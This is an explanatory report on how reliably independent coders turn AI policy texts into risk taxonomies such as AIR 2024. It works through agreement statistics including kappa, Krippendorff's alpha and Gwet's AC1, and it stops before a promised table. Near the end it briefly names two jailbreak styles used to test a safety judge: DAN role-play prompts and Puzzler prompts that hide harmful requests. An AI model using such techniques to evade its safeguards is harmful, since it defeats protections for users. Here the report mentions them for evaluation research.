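# How Reliably Independent Coders Classify AI Risks from Policy Texts

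## How policy texts become lists of AI risks

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm, usually arranged in levels from broad to specific. Researchers use these lists to compare laws and companies, and to decide what to test when they measure an AI model's safety. Many taxonomies grew out of earlier academic literature. Others come from policy texts, meaning laws, regulations, government guidelines and the rules that AI companies set for their users. To build these, people read the documents, mark each passage that names a risk, and sort the risks into categories. This method is appealing because every category is based on something a government or a company has written down. Its weakness is that policy prose is often vague, so two careful people can interpret the same clause differently.

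*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers mostly at US universities, presents a detailed taxonomy of 314 risk categories drawn from 24 policy documents. The safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 takes its test categories from this taxonomy, so one team's reading of a clause can affect a model's score. Would a second team reading the same documents arrive at the same list? If not, would the difference affect model scores?

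### The documents and the people who code them

Companies that develop large AI models usually have an acceptable use policy that states what users may not do. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected these policies from 30 developers. Some were standalone documents, while others were sections of the terms of service or part of the licence for a particular model. The policies are legally binding, and many read as lists. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, is one example. Its section on protecting people bars, among other things, "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", "real money gambling" and "unsolicited safety testing". Many entries have fewer than ten words and no definitions.

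Regulations vary in how closely their wording resembles a list of risks. *Article 5* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, opens with a ban on selling or using systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", subject to conditions about the effect on behaviour and the likelihood of harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, applying the article requires a case-by-case assessment. A researcher listing risks has to label the same passage without a specific case to assess. By contrast, an appendix to China's security requirements for generative AI lists 31 risks in short phrases, such as "gender discrimination", that are nearly categories already.

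Researchers turn such texts into data through content analysis. A coder, who is a person or, in recent work, a language model, assigns categories to text under written rules. These rules, with definitions and examples, make up the codebook. The coding unit is the piece of text that receives a code, which can be a clause, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. Sometimes coders start from a fixed list of categories. In inductive coding, they create the categories as they read. Both Klyman and the AIR 2024 team worked inductively.

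Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT, by extracting risks from earlier frameworks. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, with a single reviewer coding each risk. Researchers have since used the repository's taxonomy to code documents, but Slattery and colleagues have not yet formally studied whether independent users can apply it reliably.

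### From 24 documents to 314 categories

The AIR 2024 team started with 24 documents. Eight came from governments: the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation from the EU, the October 2023 Executive Order on AI from the United States (which President Trump revoked in January 2025), and five Chinese measures. The other 16 came from nine companies, including two successive versions of OpenAI's usage policies. The team grouped the company documents into 13 sets for comparison. It left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI, which it judged too general to add new categories. It also left out the frameworks that companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because it wanted prohibitions that bind users.

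The team then went through every line of every document, grouped related passages by hand and picked out the specific risks. It rephrased these so that overlapping wordings shared one label and distinctive ones kept their own. It used no language models or summarising tools because it feared that a model would invent content. Rephrasing probably involved much of the judgement, since the team had to decide whether two companies' different words described the same risk.

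In the last step, the team grouped the specific risks (level 4) into 45 level-3 categories, then combined those into 16 level-2 groups, and finally into four level-1 headings. They based the groupings on similarity and on the context in which the policies mention each risk.

| Level-1 heading | Level-2 groups | Level-3 categories | Level-4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| System & Operational Risks | Security Risks; Operational Misuses | 6 | 38 |
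| Content Safety Risks | Violence & Extremism; Hate/Toxicity; Sexual Content; Child Harm; Self-harm | 17 | 79 |
| Societal Risks | Political Usage; Economic Harm; Deception; Manipulation; Defamation | 14 | 52 |
| Legal & Rights-Related Risks | Fundamental Rights; Discrimination/Bias; Privacy; Criminal Activities | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

Nearly half of the 314 categories in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* fall under the legal heading, mainly because the team built many of them by crossing two lists. For privacy, it crossed violations with types of sensitive data, which gave 72 combinations. For discrimination, it crossed discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60 and implies three activities. These 132 categories make up 42% of the taxonomy. The paper describes level 4 as risks "explicitly referenced" in the documents, but a crossed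 category requires only that one document mention the activity and another mention the characteristic. A team that read the texts the same way but listed activities and characteristics separately would have 23 discrimination entries instead of 60.

### One ban at OpenAI, two at Google

AIR 2024 illustrates the extraction step with rules about professional advice. OpenAI's usage policies at the time prohibited "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice without review by a qualified professional". Google's policy for Gemma, a family of downloadable models, prohibits the unlicensed practice of any profession and gives law, medicine, accounting and finance as examples. A separate clause prohibits "misleading claims of expertise or capability", particularly in areas such as health, finance, government services and law.

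The team merged advice in law, medicine and finance into shared categories because the two companies' phrasing differed only slightly. It gave accounting and government services their own categories because no other developer's policy mentioned them. The team then placed these granular risks in the level-3 category "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category belongs to the level-2 group "Operational Misuses", which also includes automated decision-making and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems.

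That is a reasonable outcome, but a second coder could depart from it in four ways without making an obvious mistake.

Coders must first decide where each unit of text begins and ends. Gemma's clause on unlicensed practice is grammatically one prohibition, but the AIR 2024 team drew a separate risk from it for each profession. Klyman had an explicit rule for a similar problem, which was to code line by line without splitting different actions that concern the same use. A ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" therefore receives the single code "spam". It is not clear how this rule would apply to a list of professions. Longer sentences leave coders more choices. One passage in the US Executive Order lists six possible harms from AI at work, which concern workers' rights, job quality, undue surveillance, market competition, health and safety, and disruption of the labour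 force. The AIR 2024 team turned it into four level-4 categories about workers, which do not include competition or health and safety. Those two may well be elsewhere in the taxonomy, which has a category for unfair market practices, but the paper does not show which codes came from the passage, so a second team could not check.

Coders can also disagree about whether a passage names a risk at all. Gemma's list of professions is explicitly not exhaustive, so it may or may not cover unlicensed engineering, for example. Broad bans are a bigger problem. All 30 policies in Klyman's collection prohibit content that violates the law. Mistral, a French developer, relied on such a ban for societal harms, so the AIR 2024 team recorded no societal prohibitions in its policies. But fraud is a societal risk in AIR 2024 and is illegal almost everywhere, so a coder who considered what the ban legally covers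 would have recorded at least fraud. Coders must also decide whether to count passages that aren't binding, such as the recitals that explain the purpose of EU laws. The team found 23 level-3 categories in the two EU laws with recitals included, but seven when it counted only what the AI Act backs with mandatory requirements.

Coders must also choose a category. "Government services" appears in Gemma's clause about misleading claims of expertise, but not in its clause about unlicensed practice. The AIR 2024 team treated it as a risk of bad advice. A coder who took a false claim of expertise to be a kind of deception would instead put the phrase under "Misrepresentation", a level-3 category within Societal Risks, and the two codes would then differ even at level 1. More strikingly, the team placed the AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation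 under "Perpetuating Harmful Beliefs", in the Hate/Toxicity group. AIR 2024's "Manipulation" group seems a more natural fit, since the Bundesnetzagentur page describes the practices that Article 5 bans as manipulative and exploitative, or as forms of social control and surveillance.

Finally, two coders who agree on the category may still differ in how finely they divide it. AIR 2024 splits harassment into 11 level-4 risks, with separate entries for threats, intimidation, bullying, trolling and cursing. No single company's policy covers more than six of them. Klyman merged uses that overlapped substantially unless the policies phrased them distinctly, and ended with 127 categories from 30 company policies, while AIR 2024 has 314 from 24 documents. Klyman's count is slightly uncertain, because the published data file has 128 tagged categories and a note that the tagging is not exhaustive.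 Disagreement about fineness is often harmless, since 11 narrow categories can fit inside one broad one. Using broader categories is less likely to settle a dispute about whether something belongs under advice or deception.

### Scoring companies against the list

With the taxonomy finished, the AIR 2024 team used it to score the company policies. For each set of policies and each of the 45 level-3 categories, it gave one of three grades. A category counted as explicit if the policy mentioned at least one of the level-4 risks inside it. It counted as a brief mention, worth 0.5, if the policy had only general language on the subject without elaboration. Otherwise it counted as absent. A company's coverage is in effect

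coverage = (explicit categories + 0.5 × brief mentions) ÷ 45.

DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI were the four companies above 70%. Every policy set covered harassment, but none covered the disempowerment of workers, which the US Executive Order had singled out.

Two coders can agree on which categories a policy covers but give it different coverage scores because they disagree about how fully it covers them. For example, a hypothetical company with 28 explicit categories and seven brief mentions has 31.5 points, or exactly 70% coverage. If a second coder graded four of the explicit categories as brief mentions, the total would drop to 29.5 points and the coverage to about 66%.

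The two grades can be hard to tell apart, as OpenAI's advice rule shows. The version that the AIR 2024 team read named law, health and finance. A later version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, covered tailored advice "that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice". The OpenAI policy now in force gives no examples. It prohibits building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice of the kind that needs a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under the three grades, a clause that names no field looks like a brief mention, so OpenAI could lose half a point on this category for a rule that covers every licensed profession. But the same policy lists legal, medical and financial matters further down, in a rule about automating high-stakes actions without human review. A coder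 who reads the whole document may therefore decide that it names the fields, unlike one who works clause by clause. The advice entry also has a new second sentence, which forbids any suggestion that the AI itself holds professional credentials. This is close to Gemma's separate clause on misleading claims, so coders must again decide whether one bullet point is one unit or two.

Klyman coded many of the same companies' policies, which allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek has the widest coverage in AIR 2024. Among developers that release their model weights, Klyman found the most prohibited uses at Stability AI and Meta (44 each), followed by Mistral (38). DeepSeek is also in this group, so it can have had no more than 38 of the 127. The AIR 2024 team found no societal prohibitions at Mistral, which ranks third in Klyman's count. This comparison does not test reliability, because Klyman coded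 one section of DeepSeek's terms of use, whereas the AIR 2024 team also read its platform terms and model licence, and the two lists count different things at different levels of detail. Still, DeepSeek ranks first among the nine developers in AIR 2024 and outside the top three among Klyman's 12 developers with open weights, so neither ranking can be treated as a plain fact about the companies.

AIR 2024 warns that its coverage percentages do not reflect how hard a company works to reduce risks. It also notes that more coverage is not always better, since some categories in the Chinese policies, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

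### What the AIR 2024 team reported about its coding

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes the extraction as "a consistent process". It notes that governments and companies use different terms for similar things, and presents the three steps of collection, extraction and grouping as the safeguard against inconsistency. It does not report the number of coders or any figure for agreement between them, and it has no appendix.

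Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 20 level-3 categories for the Executive Order in a caption but 16 in the text. It also says that the EU, the United States and China share seven categories, but then names ten. These may be editing errors, or the paper may have grouped the same codes in two different ways. Only a record of which codes were assigned to each passage would show which explanation is right.

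The missing figure is not evidence that the team read carelessly. Grounding the list in named documents also has advantages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which assesses AIR 2024 as a benchmark, says that basing it on eight regulations and 16 company policies helps clarify whose values define harm. A reader who doubts a category can also check the source documents.

Repeating the whole exercise would be awkward, though, because two teams that each invent their own categories would word their lists differently, and deciding which entries match itself requires coding. It would be easier to keep the list fixed by having new coders independently apply the 45 level-3 categories to the same company policies, then measuring how often they choose the same grade.

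## How agreement between coders is measured

Suppose two people read the same ten clauses from company usage policies and decide whether each one names a privacy risk. Both say yes to two and no to six. They disagree on the other two, each saying yes to one. They give the same code to eight of the ten clauses, so their percent agreement is 80%.

That figure is only meaningful if the coders worked separately. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set out the conditions for a fair test: the coders follow the same written instructions without consulting each other, the units are roughly a random sample of the material, and another team could find similar coders. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that teams often break these conditions by letting coders discuss hard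 cases or by adding rules during coding. Agreement reached this way can't show whether outsiders would produce the same codes.

### Why percent agreement misleads

Percent agreement depends heavily on the number of categories. Two people choosing at random between yes and no would agree on half of the clauses. If they chose at random among the 45 level-3 categories of AIR 2024, they would agree on about 2%. Agreement of 60% is therefore poor for a yes/no question but far above chance for a choice among 45 categories.

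The agreement expected by chance depends on how common each category is. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two coders who assigned codes at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. This matters for policy texts because most clauses don't concern any given risk, and two inattentive coders can agree on nearly all of them by marking the risk as absent.

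### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Kappa coefficients correct for this by comparing the agreement that coders achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate P_e.

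Cohen's kappa, for two coders, assumes that each coder keeps to their own proportions of yes and no but assigns them at random. In the privacy example, each coder said yes to three clauses out of ten. The chance that both say yes to a given clause is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both say no is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Adding these gives P_e = 0.58, so

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

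The coders achieved about half of the agreement that was available beyond chance, which is a much less flattering description than 80%.

Fleiss' kappa allows more than two coders. For each unit, it takes the share of pairs of coders who gave the same code. If two coders say yes and a third says no, one pair out of three agrees, so the agreement on that unit is 1/3. In general, for a unit i read by N coders,

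P_i = Σ n_ij (n_ij − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1)),

where n_ij is the number of coders who put the unit in category j, and the sum runs over the categories. The average of P_i over all units is the observed agreement. For chance, Fleiss pooled all the coders' codes and summed the squared share of each category. In the privacy example, 30% of the 20 codes are yes, so P_e is again 0.58 and Fleiss' kappa is also 0.52.

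Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ when one coder says yes more often than the other. Suppose the first coder had said yes to both of the disputed clauses, making four yeses to the second coder's two. Percent agreement is still 80%, and Fleiss' kappa is still 0.52 because the pooled shares have not changed. But Cohen's P_e falls to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, so Cohen's kappa rises slightly, to 0.55, even though the first coder is now consistently readier to see a privacy risk.

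Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, because a consistent lean is also a failure to reproduce the coding. Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving. They compare the coders to two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who seldom agree but whose shared recommendations deserve more trust than those of two like-minded analysts. However, Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooled proportions for judging whether another team would get the same codes. The choice rarely matters much in practice. When they calculated chance agreement both ways in a study with 18 coders, the results never differed beyond the third decimal place.

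### Deriving Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, derives both from a table of coincidences, which counts pairs of codes within each unit. With two coders, every clause enters the table twice, once in each order. A clause that both coders marked yes adds two yes–yes pairs, while a disputed clause adds one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair. The ten privacy clauses give this table:

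| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| No | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

In total, the coders used "yes" six times and "no" 14 times. Four of the 20 pairs are mismatches, so D_o = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20.

For D_e, imagine writing the 20 codes on slips of paper, mixing them in a bag and drawing two without putting the first one back. The chance of drawing yes and then no is 6/20 × 14/19, or 84/380. Drawing no and then yes is equally likely. The expected disagreement is therefore 168/380, or 0.442. For any number of categories, the same reasoning gives

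D_e = Σ n_c n_k ÷ (n(n − 1)),

where n_c and n_k are the numbers of times the coders used categories c and k, n is the total number of codes, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of unlike categories. For the privacy clauses,

alpha = 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.442 = 0.55.

Alpha is a little higher than Fleiss' kappa because Fleiss' formula is equivalent to putting the first slip back before the second draw, which lowers the expected disagreement to 0.42. The difference shrinks as the number of codes grows. With 100 clauses in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.526 and Fleiss' kappa 0.524. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two coders with no missing codes. That is a good approximation for large samples, but not for ten clauses.

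The next table compares the coefficients on the privacy example. It includes an older coefficient, S, which treats all categories as equally likely. The last column shows what the values would be if the first coder had said yes to both disputed clauses.

| Coefficient | What it takes as chance | Chance agreement | Value | Value if one coder leans to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Every category equally likely | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
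| Cohen's kappa | Each coder's own proportions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled proportions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled proportions, drawn without replacement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

S would be a bad choice for a long risk taxonomy. With 314 categories, it sets chance agreement at 1/314, so it barely corrects for chance, even if the coders use only 20 of them. Hayes and Krippendorff reject it for this reason.

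Krippendorff's two-coder example has the same totals as the privacy clauses, with 14 codes of one kind and six of the other across ten units, but his coders disagree on four units instead of two. The extra disagreements lower percent agreement only from 80% to 60%, but they lower alpha from 0.55 to 0.10.

### More coders, missing codes and graded answers

Large policy projects seldom have two people who read everything. One coder may read only the Chinese measures, another may join late, and a third may skip a clause. Krippendorff's alpha allows the number of codes to vary between units, whereas Fleiss' kappa requires the same number for every unit. A unit with m codes yields m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and alpha gives each pair a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that every code counts once. A clause with two yes codes and one no has six ordered pairs, each counting one half, so it adds one to yes–yes,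 one to yes–no and one to no–yes. A clause that only one person coded has no pairs, so it is left out. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders leave seven of the 48 possible codes blank. Another code is excluded because it is the only one for its unit, and the remaining 40 give an alpha of 0.74.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. To do this, the researcher chooses a distance d(c, k) between every two codes, which must be zero when the codes are identical, and multiplies each pair by its distance:

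D_o = Σ o_ck d(c, k) ÷ n

D_e = Σ n_c n_k d(c, k) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Here o_ck is the entry in the coincidence table for codes c and k. For unordered (nominal) categories, the distance between any two different codes is 1. For numerical codes, it is the squared difference between them. For ranks, it depends on how many of the assigned codes lie between the two.

Squared differences suit AIR 2024's three grades for company policies, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The distance between explicit coverage and a brief mention is 0.25, and the distance between explicit coverage and absence is 1. For the hypothetical company whose second coder downgraded four explicit categories to brief mentions, the coders agree on 41 of the 45 grades. Alpha is 0.85 if all disagreements count equally and 0.93 with squared differences. Almost any researcher would accept those figures, yet the company's coverage score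 still drops by about four percentage points because the second coder gave the lower grade in all four disagreements. If each coder had given the lower grade in two of them, the coverage scores would have matched.

The choice of distance can change the result far more than this. Hayes and Krippendorff analysed ratings by five people who judged, on a four-step scale, how competitive newspaper articles made a political challenger look. Alpha was 0.76 when they treated the steps as ranks and 0.48 when they treated them as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were by only one step. Readers therefore need to know which distance was used to interpret a reported alpha.

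### Clauses with several codes

Many policy clauses name more than one risk. One coder could reasonably classify OpenAI's ban on "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" as both harassment and defamation, while another classifies it only as harassment, so the two would partly agree.

One solution is to turn each category into its own yes/no question and calculate a separate coefficient for each, which shows which categories have low agreement. Artstein and Poesio describe a project in which coders labelled the functions of utterances in dialogues. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.76 for answers to 0.15 for utterances that commit the speaker to a future action, a difference that a single average would have hidden. With 45 categories, however, this method produces 45 coefficients, many of them based on a handful of clauses.

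The alternative is to treat the whole set of codes as one answer and define a distance between sets. The Jaccard distance is one minus the proportion of codes used by both coders among those used by either. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) refines this measure and applies it to the content of summaries. In the form that Artstein and Poesio give, MASI multiplies the Jaccard distance by a second factor, which is 0 if the sets are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

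| First coder | Second coder | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, defamation | Harassment, defamation | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment, defamation | Harassment | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Harassment, defamation | Harassment, violence | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Harassment, defamation | Violence | 1 | 1 |

MASI penalizes the second row only lightly because a coder who leaves out a code has not contradicted the other coder. In the third row, each coder saw a risk that the other didn't. Some software calculates MASI by multiplying similarities instead of distances and subtracting the product from 1. The two middle rows would then be 0.67 and 0.89, so a study that uses MASI should print its formula.

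The choice of distance has some effect on alpha, though a lenient distance does not automatically raise it, because it also reduces the expected disagreement. In an experiment by Artstein and Poesio, 18 coders linked pronouns and other expressions to the things they referred to. Alpha was 0.64 with the Jaccard distance, 0.65 with Passonneau's four-step factor alone and 0.69 with the Dice distance. Differences of this size could determine whether a study meets a fixed threshold, so it is best to choose the distance before looking at the results.

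### Codes arranged in levels

A risk taxonomy with several levels needs a different kind of distance, one that reflects how closely two codes are related. In AIR 2024, "threats" and "intimidation" are separate level-4 risks within the level-3 category of harassment, so two coders who choose them disagree less than two who choose "threats" and "medical advice". A simple distance for a four-level taxonomy is 0 if the coders choose the same level-4 code, 1/4 if the most specific category their codes share is at level 3, 1/2 if it is at level 2, 3/4 if it is at level 1, and 1 if they share no category.

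The following made-up example uses codes modelled on AIR 2024. Each coder must pick one code per clause, even though several clauses are lists. The tenth clause bans using AI to write threatening legal letters.

| Clause | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats | Threats |
| 2 | Threats | Intimidation |
| 3 | Intimidation | Threats |
| 4 | Intimidation | Bullying |
| 5 | Bullying | Bullying |
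| 6 | Legal advice | Legal advice |
| 7 | Legal advice | Medical advice |
| 8 | Medical advice | Accounting advice |
| 9 | Accounting advice | Accounting advice |
| 10 | Legal advice | Threats |

At level 4, the coders agree on four of the ten clauses, and alpha is 0.30. At level 3, the codes reduce to two categories, harassment and advice in heavily regulated industries. The coders agree on nine clauses, and alpha is 0.81. The results are the same at levels 2 and 1 because the two categories belong to different level-1 headings. The same coding is therefore quite unreliable at level 4 but fairly reliable at the other three levels.

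With the graded distance, alpha for the ten clauses is 0.63. A single number is convenient, but this one is partly arbitrary, since alpha would be 0.49 if a disagreement within the same level-3 category counted as 1/2 instead of 1/4. For a taxonomy, reporting a separate alpha for each level and checking which level a given claim relies on is more informative. The claim that the policies contain 314 distinct risks relies on level 4. AIR 2024's coverage scores depend mostly on agreement at level 3, since any one level-4 risk is enough for an explicit grade.

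Distances based on a hierarchy also assume that codes far apart in the tree are far apart in meaning. Artstein and Poesio doubt that this always holds, and Gemma's clause on government services supports their doubt. The clause can be read as being about regulated advice or misrepresentation. These readings are close in meaning, but the distance between them would be the maximum.

Coders may also want to choose a higher-level code when a clause is vague. Artstein and Poesio adapt an earlier proposal that spreads a broad code evenly over the narrow codes beneath it and then measures the overlap. If one coder chooses "harassment", which has 11 level-4 risks, and the other chooses "threats", one of those risks, the overlap is 1/11 and the distance is 10/11. That distance seems large for two compatible readings, and it would grow if the taxonomy's builders split harassment into more risks, even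 if both coders' choices stayed the same.

Broader categories tend to raise agreement in real data. Artstein and Poesio report that a study by Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum on labelling English verb senses found 71% agreement with fine dictionary senses and 82% with grouped ones. But Artstein and Poesio also warn that merging categories after coding is not the same as running a study with fewer categories. Coders given only the broad categories might have read the clauses differently. So if a team codes at level 4 and reports agreement only at level 3, its figure may not apply to people who later use the level-3 list by itself.

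### Where a unit begins and ends

All of these calculations assume that the coders are looking at the same units. When coders choose the passages themselves, they may agree that a paragraph contains a risk but highlight different words. Artstein and Poesio saw this when they asked people to mark which part of a dialogue a word such as "that" referred to. In one case, nine out of ten people ended the passage at the same word, but they started it in at least four different places.

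The same experiment shows how much alpha can depend on how researchers measure such differences. When Artstein and Poesio compared positions within the whole dialogue, alpha was above 0.99, because everyone had marked text close to the pronoun and the dialogue was very long. When they compared positions relative to the pronoun, alpha was below 0.17. Treating the passages as sets of words gave values between 0.45 and 0.55.

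Krippendorff developed versions of alpha for this task, which he calls unitizing. In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (2014), he treats a document as a line that each coder cuts into relevant units and gaps. For two units that overlap, the disagreement consists of the parts that don't overlap, plus the overlapping part if the coders gave it different codes. A unit the other coder missed entirely also counts as disagreement. He calculates expected disagreement by pairing all the units with each other, regardless of where they lie.

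One can calculate alpha twice, with and without the codes. In Krippendorff's example, two coders mark nine units between them, and alpha is 0.49 with the codes and 0.52 with location alone. The coders therefore disagree mostly about where the units are, and rewriting the category definitions would do little to improve agreement.

A second family of coefficients in the same work adds up the lengths of text to which the coders gave the same code. These are useful for questions about how much text a policy devotes to a subject, but they can miss disagreements about how many risks it contains. Suppose one coder marks a 20-word clause on unlicensed practice as a single unit, while another splits it into units of 12 and eight words and gives both the same code the first coder used. A length-based coefficient shows perfect agreement because the codes match on every word, even though the first coder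 counted one prohibition and the second counted two. The version that compares whole units reflects this difference.

Measuring agreement by word or character can also raise the score, because text that neither coder marked counts as agreement. If one coder marks words 1 to 20 of a 1,000-word policy and the other marks words 11 to 30, they agree on 98% of the words but share only 10 of the 30 words that at least one of them marked. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of documents in which people marked identifying information, reports that its agreement scores were somewhat higher per character than per marked passage because of this effect.

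In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), two people independently marked up ten court cases, each choosing where passages began and ended. The paper reports a unitizing alpha for each label, calculated over the characters. It also matches the two people's passages one to one and reports how well each pair overlaps. Policy coders could use both measures too.

Fixing the units in advance, for example by making every sentence or bullet point one unit, is simpler and prevents coders from disagreeing about boundaries. But Krippendorff cautions that convenient units may not fit the subject, just as book pages rarely coincide with topics. A sentence or bullet point that lists several risks needs several codes, so any disagreement is about which set of codes to assign instead of where the boundaries fall.

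### How precise an agreement figure is

An alpha from a sample of clauses is an estimate of the alpha for all the clauses in the documents. Its sampling distribution has no simple formula, so researchers usually estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. In the most common form, a computer draws clauses at random from the sample, putting each one back, until it has a new sample of the original size. It then calculates alpha again and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

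About one in nine resamples of the ten privacy clauses contains neither of the disputed clauses and gives perfect agreement, while others give an alpha below zero. The 95% interval runs from below zero to 1, so ten clauses are almost no help in judging the coders' reliability. With 40 clauses in the same proportions, alpha is 0.53 and the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the coders could be close to guessing or quite reliable. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.43 to 0.61 would take about 400 clauses.

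Having more coders per unit also makes the estimate of agreement more precise, though how much more precise it appears depends on the resampling method. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, five people rated 40 articles, and the interval around the alpha of 0.76 was 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff also calculated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80, a common minimum standard, and a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. However, they resampled pairs of ratings rather than whole articles. An article that is hard to judge produces several disagreeing pairs, and treating those pairs as separate evidence probably makes the interval too narrow. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting documents, resamples whole units to calculate intervals for its disagreement figures.

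Policy clauses raise the same problem at the document level, because clauses from one document resemble each other. A coder who misunderstands how a company uses the word "advice" will probably make the same mistake in several places. Resampling whole documents would account for this and usually give wider confidence intervals. AIR 2024 would then have a small sample of 24 documents, even though they contain many clauses.

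James recommends reporting every agreement figure with a confidence interval and a description of how many people coded what. The description is needed because an interval computed by resampling clauses or documents does not account for the choice of coders. If only two people did the coding, the interval indicates how well those two would have agreed on other clauses. To find out whether a different pair would have agreed as well, a team has to recruit more coders.

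## Rare categories and the thresholds for acceptable agreement

Most categories in a long taxonomy are rare. If coders give every clause one code, the categories' shares add up to 100%, so the average share is about 2% for AIR 2024's 45 level-3 categories and 0.3% for its 314 level-4 categories. In a policy with 100 clauses, at least 214 of the level-4 categories would not appear. Allowing three codes per clause would raise the average level-4 share to only about 1%. So when coders treat each category as a separate yes/no question, the answer is nearly always no. This rarity affects alpha and kappa, which depend heavily on prevalence, the share of units to which a category applies.

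### The same agreement with a different alpha

Suppose two coders check 100 clauses for one category and disagree on four, each saying yes to two of them. If the category is common, they might both say yes to 48 clauses and no to another 48. If it is rare, they might both say yes to one clause and no to 95. Either way, they agree on 96% of the clauses.

The observed disagreement is 0.04 in both cases, but the expected disagreement differs. For the common category, the coders use "yes" 100 times and "no" 100 times, so D_e is 0.503 and

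alpha = 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.503 = 0.92.

For the rare category, they use "yes" six times and "no" 194 times, so D_e = 2 × 6 × 194 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.0585 and

alpha = 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.0585 = 0.32.

Coders who assigned these codes at random would disagree on about 50 clauses for the common category but only about six for the rare one. Four disagreements is therefore far better than chance for the common category but only slightly better for the rare one.

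Positive agreement, the share of yes codes that the other coder matched, shows the same problem more directly:

positive agreement = 2a ÷ (2a + b),

where a is the number of clauses that both coders marked yes and b is the number that only one did. It is 0.96 for the common category and 0.33 for the rare one. Alpha is always close to positive agreement when a category is rare, because chance alone would produce nearly all of the agreement on "no".

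### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids this drop. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes/no question,

P_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the share of yes codes among all the codes. For the rare category, π is 0.03 and P_e is 0.058, so

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.058) ÷ (1 − 0.058) = 0.96.

For the common category, AC1 is 0.92, the same as alpha.

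The gap between 0.32 and 0.96 comes from different assumptions about how coders guess. Alpha and kappa compare the coders with people who say yes to 3% of clauses at random and no to the rest. Two such people would agree on about 94% of the clauses by chance. Gwet assumes instead that coders guess only when a clause is hard, and that a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. His formula estimates the share of guessed clauses as 4π(1 − π), which is about 12% here. Half of those guesses would match by luck, so chance agreement is only 6%, and nearly all of the shared noes count as deliberate. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, point out that this chance term can never exceed 0.5, while kappa's can approach 1.

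### Rare labels in published data

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an AI model's response breaks a written safety policy. To test it, three people labelled nine sets of responses as safe or unsafe under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Because they labelled model responses rather than policy clauses, their labels illustrate the arithmetic of agreement but don't show how reliably people code laws or usage policies.

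The table below compares two of the sets. DAN prompts tell a model to play a character with no restrictions, while Puzzler prompts hide a harmful request behind clues. Suleymanov and colleagues published the unanimity and kappa figures. The other columns follow from those figures, assuming each set has 100 responses with three labels each.

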